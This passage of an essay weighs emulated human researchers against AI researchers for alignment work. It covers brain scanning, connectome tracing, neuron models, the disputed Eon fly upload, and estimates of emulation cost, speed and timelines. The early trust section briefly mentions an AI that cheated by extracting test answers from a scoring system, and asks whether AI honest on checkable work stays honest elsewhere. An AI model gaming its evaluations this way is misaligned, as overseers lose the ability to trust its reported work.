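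Carlsmith thinks the objection is serious but is somewhat reassured that capabilities research also involves judgement. Companies also want AI that can do vague, hard-to-check work in medicine and business, so they have good reasons to pay for better ways of judging such work. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. However, companies may automate capabilities research first and get to the vaguer work too late. Carlsmith also worries, as Benson-Tilsen does, that a mistake in alignment may leave no second chance. He therefore wants developers to hold back on capabilities and devote enough chips and staff to alignment, even if automation works.

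### Whether human origin earns trust

Someone who wants to upload alignment researchers could accept all of these results. If a computer can verify a proof, or a hidden test can show that a training method works, it hardly matters what sort of mind produced the work, and AI is far cheaper. But people can't check some research well and have to take it partly on trust. The disagreement is about whether a human-derived mind deserves that trust when an AI researcher does not.

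Those who favour human copies think a copy should start with the original's values and go wrong in familiar ways. Carlsmith agrees that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. The cheating supports this side, because if a human researcher had extracted the test answers from the scoring system, colleagues would reasonably doubt everything else that person had done.

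Those who favour AI researchers think that trust in a mind should depend on evidence about that particular mind, wherever it came from. Developers can test one model in thousands of situations, read its reasoning and study its internal workings. Well-meaning human experts disagree about alignment, so at least some of them must be wrong, and copying them would copy their mistakes. The argument for trusting copies also applies only to accurate copies. Carlsmith supports careful efforts to develop emulation and would like AI to help with them, but he thinks it unwise to count on emulation because, even with that help, it would probably require a significant slowdown in AI development.

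Much of the dispute is about whether a mind that is honest about things people can check will also be honest about things they can't. We have long experience of judging this in human beings, but not in people running as software at several times normal speed. Researchers have only begun to test it in AI.

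## Can one person's brain be scanned and made to run?

Whether an emulated researcher would deserve more trust than an AI one matters only if somebody can make the emulation. So far nobody has made a convincing emulation of any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. The effort has been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

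When Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published their roadmap for emulation in 2008, the worm C. elegans was the only animal with a complete connectome, a map of which neurons connect to each other and where. Researchers have since completed connectomes of adult fruit flies, which have more than 400 times as many neurons. They can also record about a million neurons at once in a living mouse, up from a few thousand.

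To emulate a person, technicians would preserve the brain, slice it, probably expand the slices, and image them all. Software would trace each neuron through the images to produce the connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Researchers would also need a functional model, which describes how neurons and synapses respond to signals and change over time. They would run the connectome and the model together on a computer, connect this emulation to a real or virtual body, and compare its behaviour with the original person's.

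### Preserving and imaging the brain

Scanning destroys the brain. Laboratories fix an animal's brain tissue with chemicals as the animal dies, then remove the brain and cut it into pieces. Slabs about a millimetre thick work well, because chemicals spread too slowly through anything much larger. Cutting clean slabs gets harder as brains get bigger, and any tissue lost at a cut breaks the axons that cross it. (Axons are the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other neurons.)

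The images have to be detailed enough to show the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gaps between neurons at synapses, which are 20 to 30 nanometres wide. At a resolution of 20 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. A map of the Earth's surface with one pixel per square millimetre would have about three times as many.

Two methods can produce such images of useful amounts of tissue. Electron microscopes fire beams of electrons at extremely thin layers of brain, and the fastest machines use 91 beams at once. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly until they are visible separately under an ordinary light microscope. In 2025 the developers of a version called LICONN expanded mouse brain tissue about 16 times in each direction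 and traced the neurons about as accurately as others do with electron microscopes.

The table scales figures from Zanichelli and colleagues up to a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres. A microscope-year is one microscope running continuously for a year.

| | Electron microscopy (91 beams) | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100–200 million voxels a second | 17 million voxels a second |
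| Time for a human brain | About 190,000 microscope-years at top speed | About 900,000 microscope-years |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5–10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| What it shows | Shapes of neurons and synapses | The same shapes, plus any proteins that technicians have labelled |
| What it misses | Nearly all molecular detail, including types of receptor | Any protein that nobody labelled |

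An electron microscope covers four or five times as much tissue as LICONN, but it can cost dozens of times as much. Expansion microscopy also has more room to improve, because LICONN used a standard microscope not designed for speed. Its greatest advantage is that it can show proteins, and an emulation will probably need that information.

### Two estimates of the scanning bill

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad worked out what it would cost to scan a human brain and spinal cord in ten years with expansion microscopy. He assumed the tissue would expand 11-fold in each direction, which multiplies its volume by 11³, or 1,331. He also assumed one microscope scans 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres of expanded tissue a second and costs $200,000.

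1,400 cm³ × 1,331 ≈ 1.9 m³ of expanded tissue

1.9 m³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (3 × 10⁸ seconds in ten years) ≈ 600,000 microscopes

600,000 × $200,000 = $120 billion

This leaves out research, staff and running costs. At one microscope per square metre, the machines would fill a floor about the size of Tesla's Nevada factory. But mass production should make them cheaper. One participant in the dialogue noted that if the price falls by 20% every time total output doubles, the last microscopes would cost 1.4% as much as the first.

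A 2026 estimate for the same job is only about $4 billion. It starts from LICONN's actual speed of a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of brain in 6.5 hours. It assumes that engineers combine LICONN's way of preparing tissue with ExA-SPIM, a microscope that records 56 times as many voxels a second. This would reduce the work from 900,000 microscope-years to 16,000.

| Assumption | Davidad, 2023 | 2026 estimate |
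|---|---|---|
| Volume before expansion | 1,400 cm³ | 1,200 cm³ |
| Unexpanded brain covered per microscope per second | About 7.5 cubic micrometres | About 2,400 cubic micrometres |
| Total work | 6 million microscope-years | 16,000 microscope-years |
| Time allowed | 10 years | 1 year |
| Microscopes needed | 600,000 | 16,000 |
| Price of each | $200,000 | Up to $250,000 |
| Total for microscopes | $120 billion | $4 billion |

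The volume and the price per microscope hardly differ between the estimates, but the speed is about 300 times higher in the newer one. The totals understate this difference because davidad allowed ten years for the scan and the newer estimate allows less. With ten years, the newer estimate would need only 1,600 microscopes, at a cost of $400 million.

However, nobody has built the combined system. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres at best, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. At the speed LICONN has achieved, a ten-year scan would need about 90,000 microscopes, or $22 billion at the same price per microscope. A microscope can distinguish about four to six labels in one pass, so labelling 20 proteins would mean imaging the whole brain four or five times. A one-year scan would then cost $16 billion to $20 billion, even with the faster system. Still, better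 microscopes could plausibly make imaging affordable for a large government project.

Davidad also estimated the cost of a cheaper method, which uses X-rays from particle accelerators called synchrotrons. X-rays pass through thick tissue, so the brain needs much less slicing. He estimated that if X-ray beamlines became ten times faster, 300 of them at $10 million each could scan an expanded brain in ten years for $3 billion. But X-rays can distinguish very few labels, so this would work only if a synapse's receptors can be inferred from its shape. A consortium of about ten synchrotrons plans to map a whole human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to locate cells and long fibres but not to show individual synapses.

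### Tracing 86 billion neurons

Turning the images into a connectome could easily cost more than taking them. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 of them. A tracing mistake in any one can cut the axon in two or join it to a different neuron. Software does most of the tracing, and people then look for its mistakes.

The full cost of mapping one neuron, from preparing the tissue to checking the result, has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are also harder to trace, because they are larger and have more complicated shapes. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to map its neurons is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It came from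 an epilepsy operation and contains about 16,000 cells. When the researchers released the data, they had fully checked only 104 of the cells, which took an expert more than three and a half hours per cell.

The estimates for microscopes therefore mean little unless software takes over nearly all the checking, though that software is improving fast. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 system called PATHFINDER that let people check neurons 84 times faster on high-quality images. Davidad considered image analysis the easiest part of the project for AI to speed up, and AI has become far more capable since then.

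Another approach is to give every neuron its own label. The research organisation E11 Bio used viruses to make mouse neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins. If a cut or a bad image interrupts the path of an axon, software can match the pieces by their combination of proteins. This made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But to use this method on a person, doctors would have to get the viruses into almost every neuron of a living brain, and the best injections into the bloodstream reach only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

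### Why the wiring is not enough

At most synapses, one neuron releases a chemical, and receptor proteins on the next neuron turn it into an electrical signal. The number and type of receptors determine the signal's strength and duration, and whether it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Different receptors look the same under an electron microscope. A perfect connectome could therefore show that one neuron connects to another without showing what the connection does.

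Davidad argued that emulating a brain requires knowing what is in its cell membranes, which he thought meant the amounts of at least dozens of kinds of protein throughout each neuron. He reasoned that people can react in a fraction of a second, so the individual steps must be faster still. Chemicals can't drift far in that time, except across the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else that happens so quickly must be electrical, and the voltages that matter occur across cell membranes. He was about 70% confident that the membrane proteins would be an obstacle, and about 30% confident that glia would be. Glia are the brain's other main type of cell, and researchers understand their role much less well.

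A commenter objected that this argument covers only quick reactions. Thinking about something for five minutes may also depend on slower chemical changes. This criticism is fair, so davidad's list of proteins is a minimum.

The best evidence that wiring is not enough comes from the worm. In a 2023 experiment, researchers used light to activate single neurons while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they don't touch. Worms rely on this signalling unusually heavily, so the mismatch may be smaller in people. But human brains use it too, and researchers can monitor only a small fraction of the chemicals involved.

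A scan might not have to measure every receptor. Davidad suggested labelling receptors in samples from each area of the brain and learning how they relate to the shapes of synapses. If the relationship is close enough, a scan of shapes alone would be enough for the rest of the brain, and the cheap X-ray method might work. LICONN's developers trained a model that accurately predicts from shape alone where certain synaptic proteins are. But those proteins mainly show where the two sides of a synapse are, and nobody has shown that shape also reveals how many receptors of each type are present.

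Researchers should settle this before scanning a person. If they found out afterwards that they should have labelled one more protein, the information might be permanently lost.

### The rules that make a brain run

The functional model has to cover events lasting from less than a millisecond to several weeks. Researchers understand the fastest ones best. A common simple model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, has one equation:

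τ × du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R × I

Here u is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, u₀ is its resting voltage, I is the current coming in and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires an electrical pulse called a spike, and u resets.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more realistic model in 1952, based on experiments on squid. It calculates the flows of sodium and potassium separately and reproduces the shape of a spike. A modeller can also divide a neuron into compartments, since its branches do some processing of their own. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs. A more detailed model needs more computing power, and the scan has to take more measurements from each neuron.

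| Timescale | What happens | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages change and neurons fire | Good models, though the necessary level of detail is unknown |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Usable models |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | Rules that fit particular laboratory experiments |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear, and branches regrow | Poor |

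The lasting changes in the final two rows are called plasticity, and they are how a brain learns and remembers. Under the best-known rule for these changes, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron tends to fire just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Researchers found such rules by stimulating neurons in regular patterns, and don't know whether they also hold for the irregular activity of a working brain.

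Plasticity is the least understood part, mainly because it is hard to observe. To learn how a synapse changes, a researcher would want to measure it in full detail before and after the animal learns something. But the microscopes that show enough detail require dead tissue, so each synapse can be measured only once. Methods that work on living brains miss most of the molecules. Neurons in a dish are easier to study, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

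The slower changes also depend on which genes are active and which proteins the cell is making, and sleep, stress, hormones and drugs can all affect them. Some common sedatives interfere with forming memories but leave people able to talk and move. This suggests that an emulation could seem normal for a short time even if its rules for learning were badly wrong.

One direct approach would be to grow huge numbers of human neurons, stimulate each batch differently, and preserve them at different moments to see what has changed. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. But the rules for how neurons change are probably similar in everyone, so most of this work would need doing only once, though each new person would need a new scan.

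Without plasticity, the result would be a frozen emulation, the forgetful kind that davidad expected.

### What researchers have run so far

Researchers have had the worm's connectome since 1986, but the most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes only 136 of the worm's neurons. It simulates them in detail, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that let charged particles through the membrane), and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The body's movements change what the model senses, which affects its next movement. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical signal much as a real one does, but it does nothing else and can't learn. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no worm simulation includes neuropeptides, the signalling chemicals that help explain why the worm's activity doesn't follow its wiring.

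The most impressive fly model covers almost the whole brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report on emulation, and colleagues turned a connectome of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They fitted only one number, which sets the strength of every synapse, so that stimulating the neurons that taste sugar would produce about the right amount of activity in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

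The model then made predictions about feeding and grooming, such as which neurons would respond to a taste and which ones a behaviour depends on. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. This is good evidence that wiring contains a lot of information about function, at least for simple reflexes. But the model has no learning and no direct electrical connections between neurons, and it treats chemicals such as dopamine as if they simply excited other neurons. Its neurons are also silent until stimulated, while a living brain is always active, so the model could not have anything like a train of thought.

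Researchers have simulated pieces of mammalian brains. The Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in the rat's cortex, with 14.2 billion synapses. It had no connectome to work from, so its software placed synapses where neurons' branches came close together and then removed enough to match the density in real tissue. The resulting model is a plausible piece of rat brain, but it doesn't reproduce the brain of any particular rat.

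The same problem is much worse in the simulations that reach human size. The largest in the 2025 report, the Digital Twin Brain, has 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its developers estimated the connections from brain scans that average over cubes of tissue three millimetres wide, then adjusted the model until its overall activity resembled a person's. After training, it could partly predict how people would rate the emotional content of pictures. The simulation shows that computers can handle a network this big, but it contains no data on the individual synapses that would make the brain a particular person's, and it has no long-term learning.

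Synaptic connections differ even between genetically identical animals. As many as 40% to 50% of them can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A model of an average human brain, however accurate, would therefore not be a copy of any particular person's brain.

### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

In 2026 the private company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. It had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated fly body, which performed several natural behaviours. The news spread widely, and many neuroscientists and AI researchers objected. Eon had released no paper or code and had barely described its methods, so outsiders could not tell how much of the behaviour came from the model brain.

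The objection is serious because of how researchers usually build such systems. Nobody knows exactly how activity in a fly's brain becomes movement in its joints, so modellers often fill this gap with an artificial neural network that they train until the body moves correctly. The trained network can make up for almost any error in the brain model.

A group at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem with a deliberately absurd experiment, *The digital sphinx*, in which a simulated worm brain controlled a simulated fly body. They built a network of all 302 neurons from the worm's connectome and kept it fixed. One trainable network translated the fly body's sensations into input for the worm brain, and another translated the worm brain's activity into leg movements. They used reinforcement learning to reward the system for moving like real flies, and the simulated fly learned to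 walk.

Worms have no legs, so their wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six. Only the networks on either side of the worm brain were trained. The group suggested that a random network would have worked just as well in place of the worm brain. If so, a fly body that walks convincingly is almost no evidence that the brain inside the system works like a fly's.

The eLife reviewers of *The digital sphinx* agreed with its main message, and one called Eon's use of "brain uploading" deceptive. But they found weaknesses in the experiment. The group had not tried a random network, or the worm's neurons with their connections shuffled. One reviewer pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically and flies walk in a rhythm, so the worm brain might have supplied something useful. Another asked how the group could have recognised a useless model if they had not known from the start that it was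 absurd. Eon had also published so little that the group had to choose its own task and design, so the paper shows that this kind of demonstration can mislead, but it does not show exactly what Eon did.

The missing test, scrambling the connectome, is a good one for any claimed upload. If the behaviour is just as good afterwards, the connectome isn't responsible for it. Some earlier fly models have done well on tests like this. A 2024 model of the fly's visual system, which also used training, lost much of its ability to detect motion when its developers removed the correct wiring or changed which synapses excite and which inhibit. Shiu's model made predictions that experimenters could check by switching off neurons in living flies. In that sense, both models provide better evidence than a video of a walking fly, though neither is an upload.

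The word "upload" also suggests a copy of one particular animal, so an upload of a fly should have that fly's own habits. For example, genetically identical flies can have different preferences for turning left or right that last for days, and a faithful copy would share the original's preference.

### Better maps, and the test for a human copy

Newer connectomes should leave fewer gaps for a trained network to fill. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain came from a female, and maps of the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, came from other flies. In 2025 a team led from the Janelia research campus in Virginia released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. For the first time, researchers could follow connections from the brain into the nerve cord in a single adult fly. They still need to know how strong those connections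 are and how the muscles respond.

Zebrafish may be more useful for learning how to infer a brain's function from its structure. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one young fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then imaged the same fish's brain to map its connectome, which they expected to finish in about 2026. With both datasets, modellers can check whether they can predict a brain's activity from its own wiring. But the recording captures only about one image a second, which is too slow to show separate spikes.

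The MICrONS consortium has combined recordings of neural activity in a mouse with a map of one cubic millimetre of its visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By early 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons for errors. The next projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. One of them plans to use two 91-beam microscopes for five years. Mapping a whole mouse brain in that time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes.

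Recording every neuron also stops being possible at the size of a mouse brain, because light scatters too much for microscopes to pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep in a living brain. Modellers will therefore have to learn to predict activity from structure in small animals, then trust the method in larger ones.

In human patients, a recent probe recorded about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery. With so few neurons recorded, nobody could compare a human emulation with its original neuron by neuron, so its makers would have to test the method on other systems first. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the participants discussed using organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an entire organoid while it is alive, scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan produces the same activity.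 Sandberg suggested an even cheaper test, making a fake scan of brain tissue from an artificial network whose workings are already known and seeing whether the researchers' methods recover what the network does.

Neither test would show that a memory can survive the process. To test that, the organiser of the dialogue suggested teaching a worm where to look for food, scanning it, and seeing whether the emulation goes to the same place. As far as the published record shows, nobody has done this.

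If it worked in animals, the same test could be much richer with a human copy. Friends and relatives could ask the copy about shared events that were never written down, which an imitation could only guess at. A perfect score would show that old memories had survived, but not that the copy could form new ones.

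## The cost, speed and date of an emulated researcher

Even with a perfect brain scan and complete rules for how neurons behave, running an emulation would require an enormous computer. A LessWrong memo that djbinder posted in April 2026 is the fullest attempt to estimate how large a computer it would take and what that means for AI safety.

djbinder is almost certainly Damon Binder. Random Lives' *Damon Binder* describes a physicist who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, and djbinder gives the same career. Binder is not a neuroscientist, and he took most of his biology from the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. He also relied heavily on Claude for rough calculations, and Claude wrote most of the appendices that contain them, so the steps are worth checking.

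### Why memory decides the number of chips

Binder starts with a fairly detailed model in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. The computer updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per simulated second. Nearly all the arithmetic goes on the synapses:

170 trillion synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 steps ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

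An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this kind of irregular work, so the arithmetic would take about 200,000 chips. Fetching the data would take about nine million, because at 16 bytes per synapse the computer would have to read 27 billion gigabytes every second, and an H100 reads about 3,000.

Most of this effort is wasted, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second and little happens at its synapses in between. Binder would therefore update each synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how it should have changed since the last update. This cuts the arithmetic for synapses several hundredfold, but the whole simulation gets only 10 to 50 times faster because the neurons still need updating at every step and the chips still have to exchange signals. If the simulation also used less precise numbers, about 5,000 chips could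 do the arithmetic.

But the chips must hold the state of every synapse in memory, including the idle ones, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. The table shows how Binder's estimate changes with his assumptions. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

| What the chips have to hold | Memory | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses with no long-term learning | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| The same, plus the data that plasticity requires | About 5 petabytes | About 60,000 |
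| The same, with less precise numbers | About 3.5 petabytes | About 40,000 |
| The same, after deleting many weak synapses | About 2 petabytes | About 20,000 |
| The same, after deleting most synapses | About 1 petabyte | About 10,000 |

Binder's central estimate is 20,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Any figure below 40,000 depends on deleting synapses, which he admits nobody has validated in a realistic brain simulation. Deleting them seems especially risky for a copy of a researcher, since weak synapses may store some of what the person knows. So 40,000 is a better guess than 20,000 for an emulation that can learn and keeps all its synapses. If the plasticity data needs full precision, the memory rises to about 4.5 petabytes and the chip count to about 56,000.

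Max Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), but this is weak confirmation because he co-wrote the report that Binder relies on and assumes the simplest possible neurons. The agreement about hardware limits is more convincing. Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that the main bottlenecks for mammalian brains are memory capacity and the connections between chips.

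### Why an emulation can't think much faster than a person

Before an emulation can move on to the next 0.1-millisecond step, every chip has to finish the current one and pass on its signals. At N times human speed, the time available for each step is

100 ÷ N microseconds

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds per step to do their arithmetic. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the arithmetic. Binder therefore puts the maximum at about five times human speed.

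More chips would help up to a point. With 40,000 chips, the arithmetic for each step would take under 6 microseconds, so ten times human speed might be possible. At a hundred times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and come back, and adding chips would not shorten that delay. Salamon's emulations running a thousand times faster than people would need a very different kind of computer.

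Even five times looks optimistic on Binder's own figures. If each neuron fires once a second, updating the synapses at human speed moves about 11 petabytes of data a second. The 20,000 chips could move 60 petabytes a second in ideal conditions, but Binder expects only 10% to 30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes, because the reads and writes are scattered. That is about enough for human speed, but five times human speed would need 55. Deleting weak synapses cuts the traffic by less than half in his central case. Unless chips get much faster memory, one to three times human speed seems more realistic.

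Existing simulations are far slower still. The human-sized Digital Twin Brain took about two minutes to simulate one second. Schons notes that it had an average of 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the number needed, and that its chips spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. Reaching five times human speed would mean running about 600 times faster, with more synapses and more complicated neurons. Newer hardware and Binder's shortcut for idle synapses should close much of this gap. But he calls the delay in passing signals between chips the biggest unknown in his calculation, because the published tests of the shortcut used a single chip.

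### The price of an hour's thought

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so Binder's central emulation costs

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour

An emulation running at one to five times human speed costs $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of human-equivalent work. Binder puts a senior professional at about $200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive. A working year of 2,000 hours costs $16 million to $80 million for the emulation and $400,000 for the person.

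His cheapest and most expensive emulations, both running at five times human speed, would cost $4,000 and $16,000 an hour. The lower figure is not achievable on his own assumptions, because with only 10,000 chips the arithmetic for one step would take about 23 microseconds, and five times human speed allows 20. Given this and the problem with memory traffic, the true price on present chips is probably nearer $40,000 than $8,000.

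AI is the more important competitor. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models are much larger. Binder also compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. An AI model needs a few cents of computing, while an emulation needs several hours at $40,000. He concedes that these comparisons are not like for like, since the two memos might not be equally good. But the emulation's memo would have to be worth about a million times more to justify its cost.

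There would also be few emulations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The total had tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it tripled again in 2026, it would now be about 45 million, slightly above the 40 million Binder assumed.

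| Chips per emulation | Emulations on 1% of 45 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45 |
| 20,000 | 22 |
| 40,000 | 11 |

Renting that 1% for a year would cost about $8 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had used all of them, it could have run about 85 emulations.

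These counts are rough, partly because an H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip calculates, while an emulation mostly needs memory. The H100 is also going out of date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the H100 brings in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and that the newer B300 now brings in most of it.

### What could make emulations cheaper

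The simplest common neuron model, leaky integrate-and-fire, needs roughly a hundredth of the arithmetic of Binder's five-compartment neuron, possibly less. Using it would barely reduce the number of chips, because the synapses would take up the same memory. The emulation might run somewhat faster, though, because each step would have more time left for passing signals.

Distillation, which means training a smaller network to reproduce what a larger system does, could save much more. Binder thinks this could work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour, especially if the smaller network can learn from the activity of each brain region as well as from what the emulation says and does. He is much less confident that it could reproduce how a person's beliefs change over months or years. To train the smaller network on those changes, the developers might have to run the full emulation for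 years of its own time, at full cost. The result would also be closer to an imitation model than to an emulation, so people would have less reason to trust it in new situations.

The most hopeful figure comes from Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computation needed to match the brain's abilities. Its central figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 1/600 of what Binder's emulation needs even after his savings. One H100 can reach that speed on work that suits it, but about 15 would be needed at the slower rate Binder assumes for brain simulation. An hour of thought would then cost $2 to $30, less than a person's wages, and 1% of the world's AI chips could run at least 30,000 minds.

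But Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match what brains do by any method. A program that efficient might work nothing like a brain, and his figure doesn't cover the memory needed to store one person's synapses. Anyone who knew how to write such a program could probably also build a capable AI that copies nobody. Binder expects this to remain true however cheap emulations become, because the brain evolved within the limits of living tissue, and much of it does things a researcher at a computer doesn't need.

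Chips will also get cheaper. Binder uses 2026 prices, which make sense if emulation arrives soon after an early AGI but not if it takes decades. If the price of computing halved every three years, it would fall about a hundredfold in twenty years, and Binder's $40,000 an hour would become about $400. Cheaper chips would also reduce the cost of running AI models.

### The late 2040s, or much later

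Forecasters have long put human emulation around the middle of the century. According to LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation*, the 2008 roadmap concluded that emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology kept improving and enough money was available. Sandberg later gave 2064 as his median date, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

Schons made the most detailed recent forecast. He thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, could arrive in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The mouse could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human could take another 20 to 50 years, which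 puts a human emulation somewhere between roughly 2047 and 2100.

A copy of a particular researcher would come even later. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their makers will have to combine data from many brains. Binder thinks the forecast also describes a frozen emulation. That may be unfair to Schons, who lists plasticity among the things any viable emulation must include, but the computing estimates in the 2025 report leave out long-term plasticity.

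There are some reasons to expect faster progress. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to check the tracing. Schons read it at the time and thought emulation was absurd, but by 2026 he thought the same map might take about five years and $100 million. Binder guesses that funding for emulation itself is only in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. He accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry's would bring the date forward, but doubts that anyone will spend that much before AGI.

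Binder expected AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. The length of tasks AI can complete has kept doubling every few months since he wrote, which makes the longer end of his range look less likely. Without a deliberate slowdown, AGI will almost certainly come before a human emulation.

### How much time AGI could save

If AGI arrives first, it could help to build emulations. Binder estimates how long building them would take if AI made all the thinking and data analysis almost free.

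| Step | Time | Why AI can't skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Neurons take 1–3 months to mature in a dish, and the work needs at least two batches |
| Test the whole method on mice | 2–4 months | Each scan takes weeks, and a mistake means scanning another mouse |
| Scan the person | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

These steps mostly have to be done in sequence. Binder thinks they could take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment, but that more than a year is more realistic. Elsewhere in the memo he mentions several years. Careful developers would probably want to try the method on monkeys before killing a person to scan them, which would take more time.

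Building the microscopes could cause further delay. Binder's fastest scanning method needs 16,000 microscopes for a one-year scan, so finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Binder expects factories to build the new ones during the earlier steps. Production would have to grow at least a hundredfold in about a year, for a design that nobody has yet shown to work.

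Schons is also sceptical that AI would save as much time as people hope, because the work is mostly handling tissue, and dozens of steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a project would take 20 years, with 10 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for cells, chemicals and machines. Even with infinitely fast thinking, it would still take 10 years. Binder's forecast of a year or so therefore assumes that AGI could also remove most of the waiting, by choosing better experiments and running many of them in parallel. That may be right for growing neurons and taking images, but it is less plausible for checking that an emulation stays sane and keeps learning normally over several years, because an emulation running at one to five times human speed could take years to check.

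The fastest way to get an emulated researcher is therefore probably to build AGI first, but anyone who wants to use emulations to make AGI safe needs them before AGI is built.

### A long slowdown in AI

Binder thinks emulation could still matter if governments recognised the danger and agreed to a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI. Developers would then have time to build emulations, and the emulations would not immediately be made obsolete by better AI. He estimates how much it would help to spend $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives.

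He assumes that AGI already exists when the moratorium begins, that emulations then take T = 12 months to build, and that earlier funding would save Δ = 0.3 months. The saving is so small because AGI could quickly redo most of the earlier research. It matters only if the moratorium collapses during that short interval. If the chance of collapse each month is h, the probability of this is about

Δ × h × e^(−hT)

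This is highest when h is 1/T, so that the moratorium lasts about as long as the work on average. The result is then Δ/(e × T) = 0.3/(2.72 × 12), or about 0.9%. Binder uses 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be so convenient. He then gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance of a moratorium if so, and a fall of 10 percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe if emulations arrive in time:

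0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.0003%

This is a reduction of three in a million for $100 million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is equivalent to saving about 24,000 people now alive, for roughly $4,000 each. Binder still concludes that the money would probably not be well spent, presumably because he thinks other ways of reducing the same risk do more per dollar. He is more open to spending $10 million, which he thinks would save half as much time for a tenth of the price.

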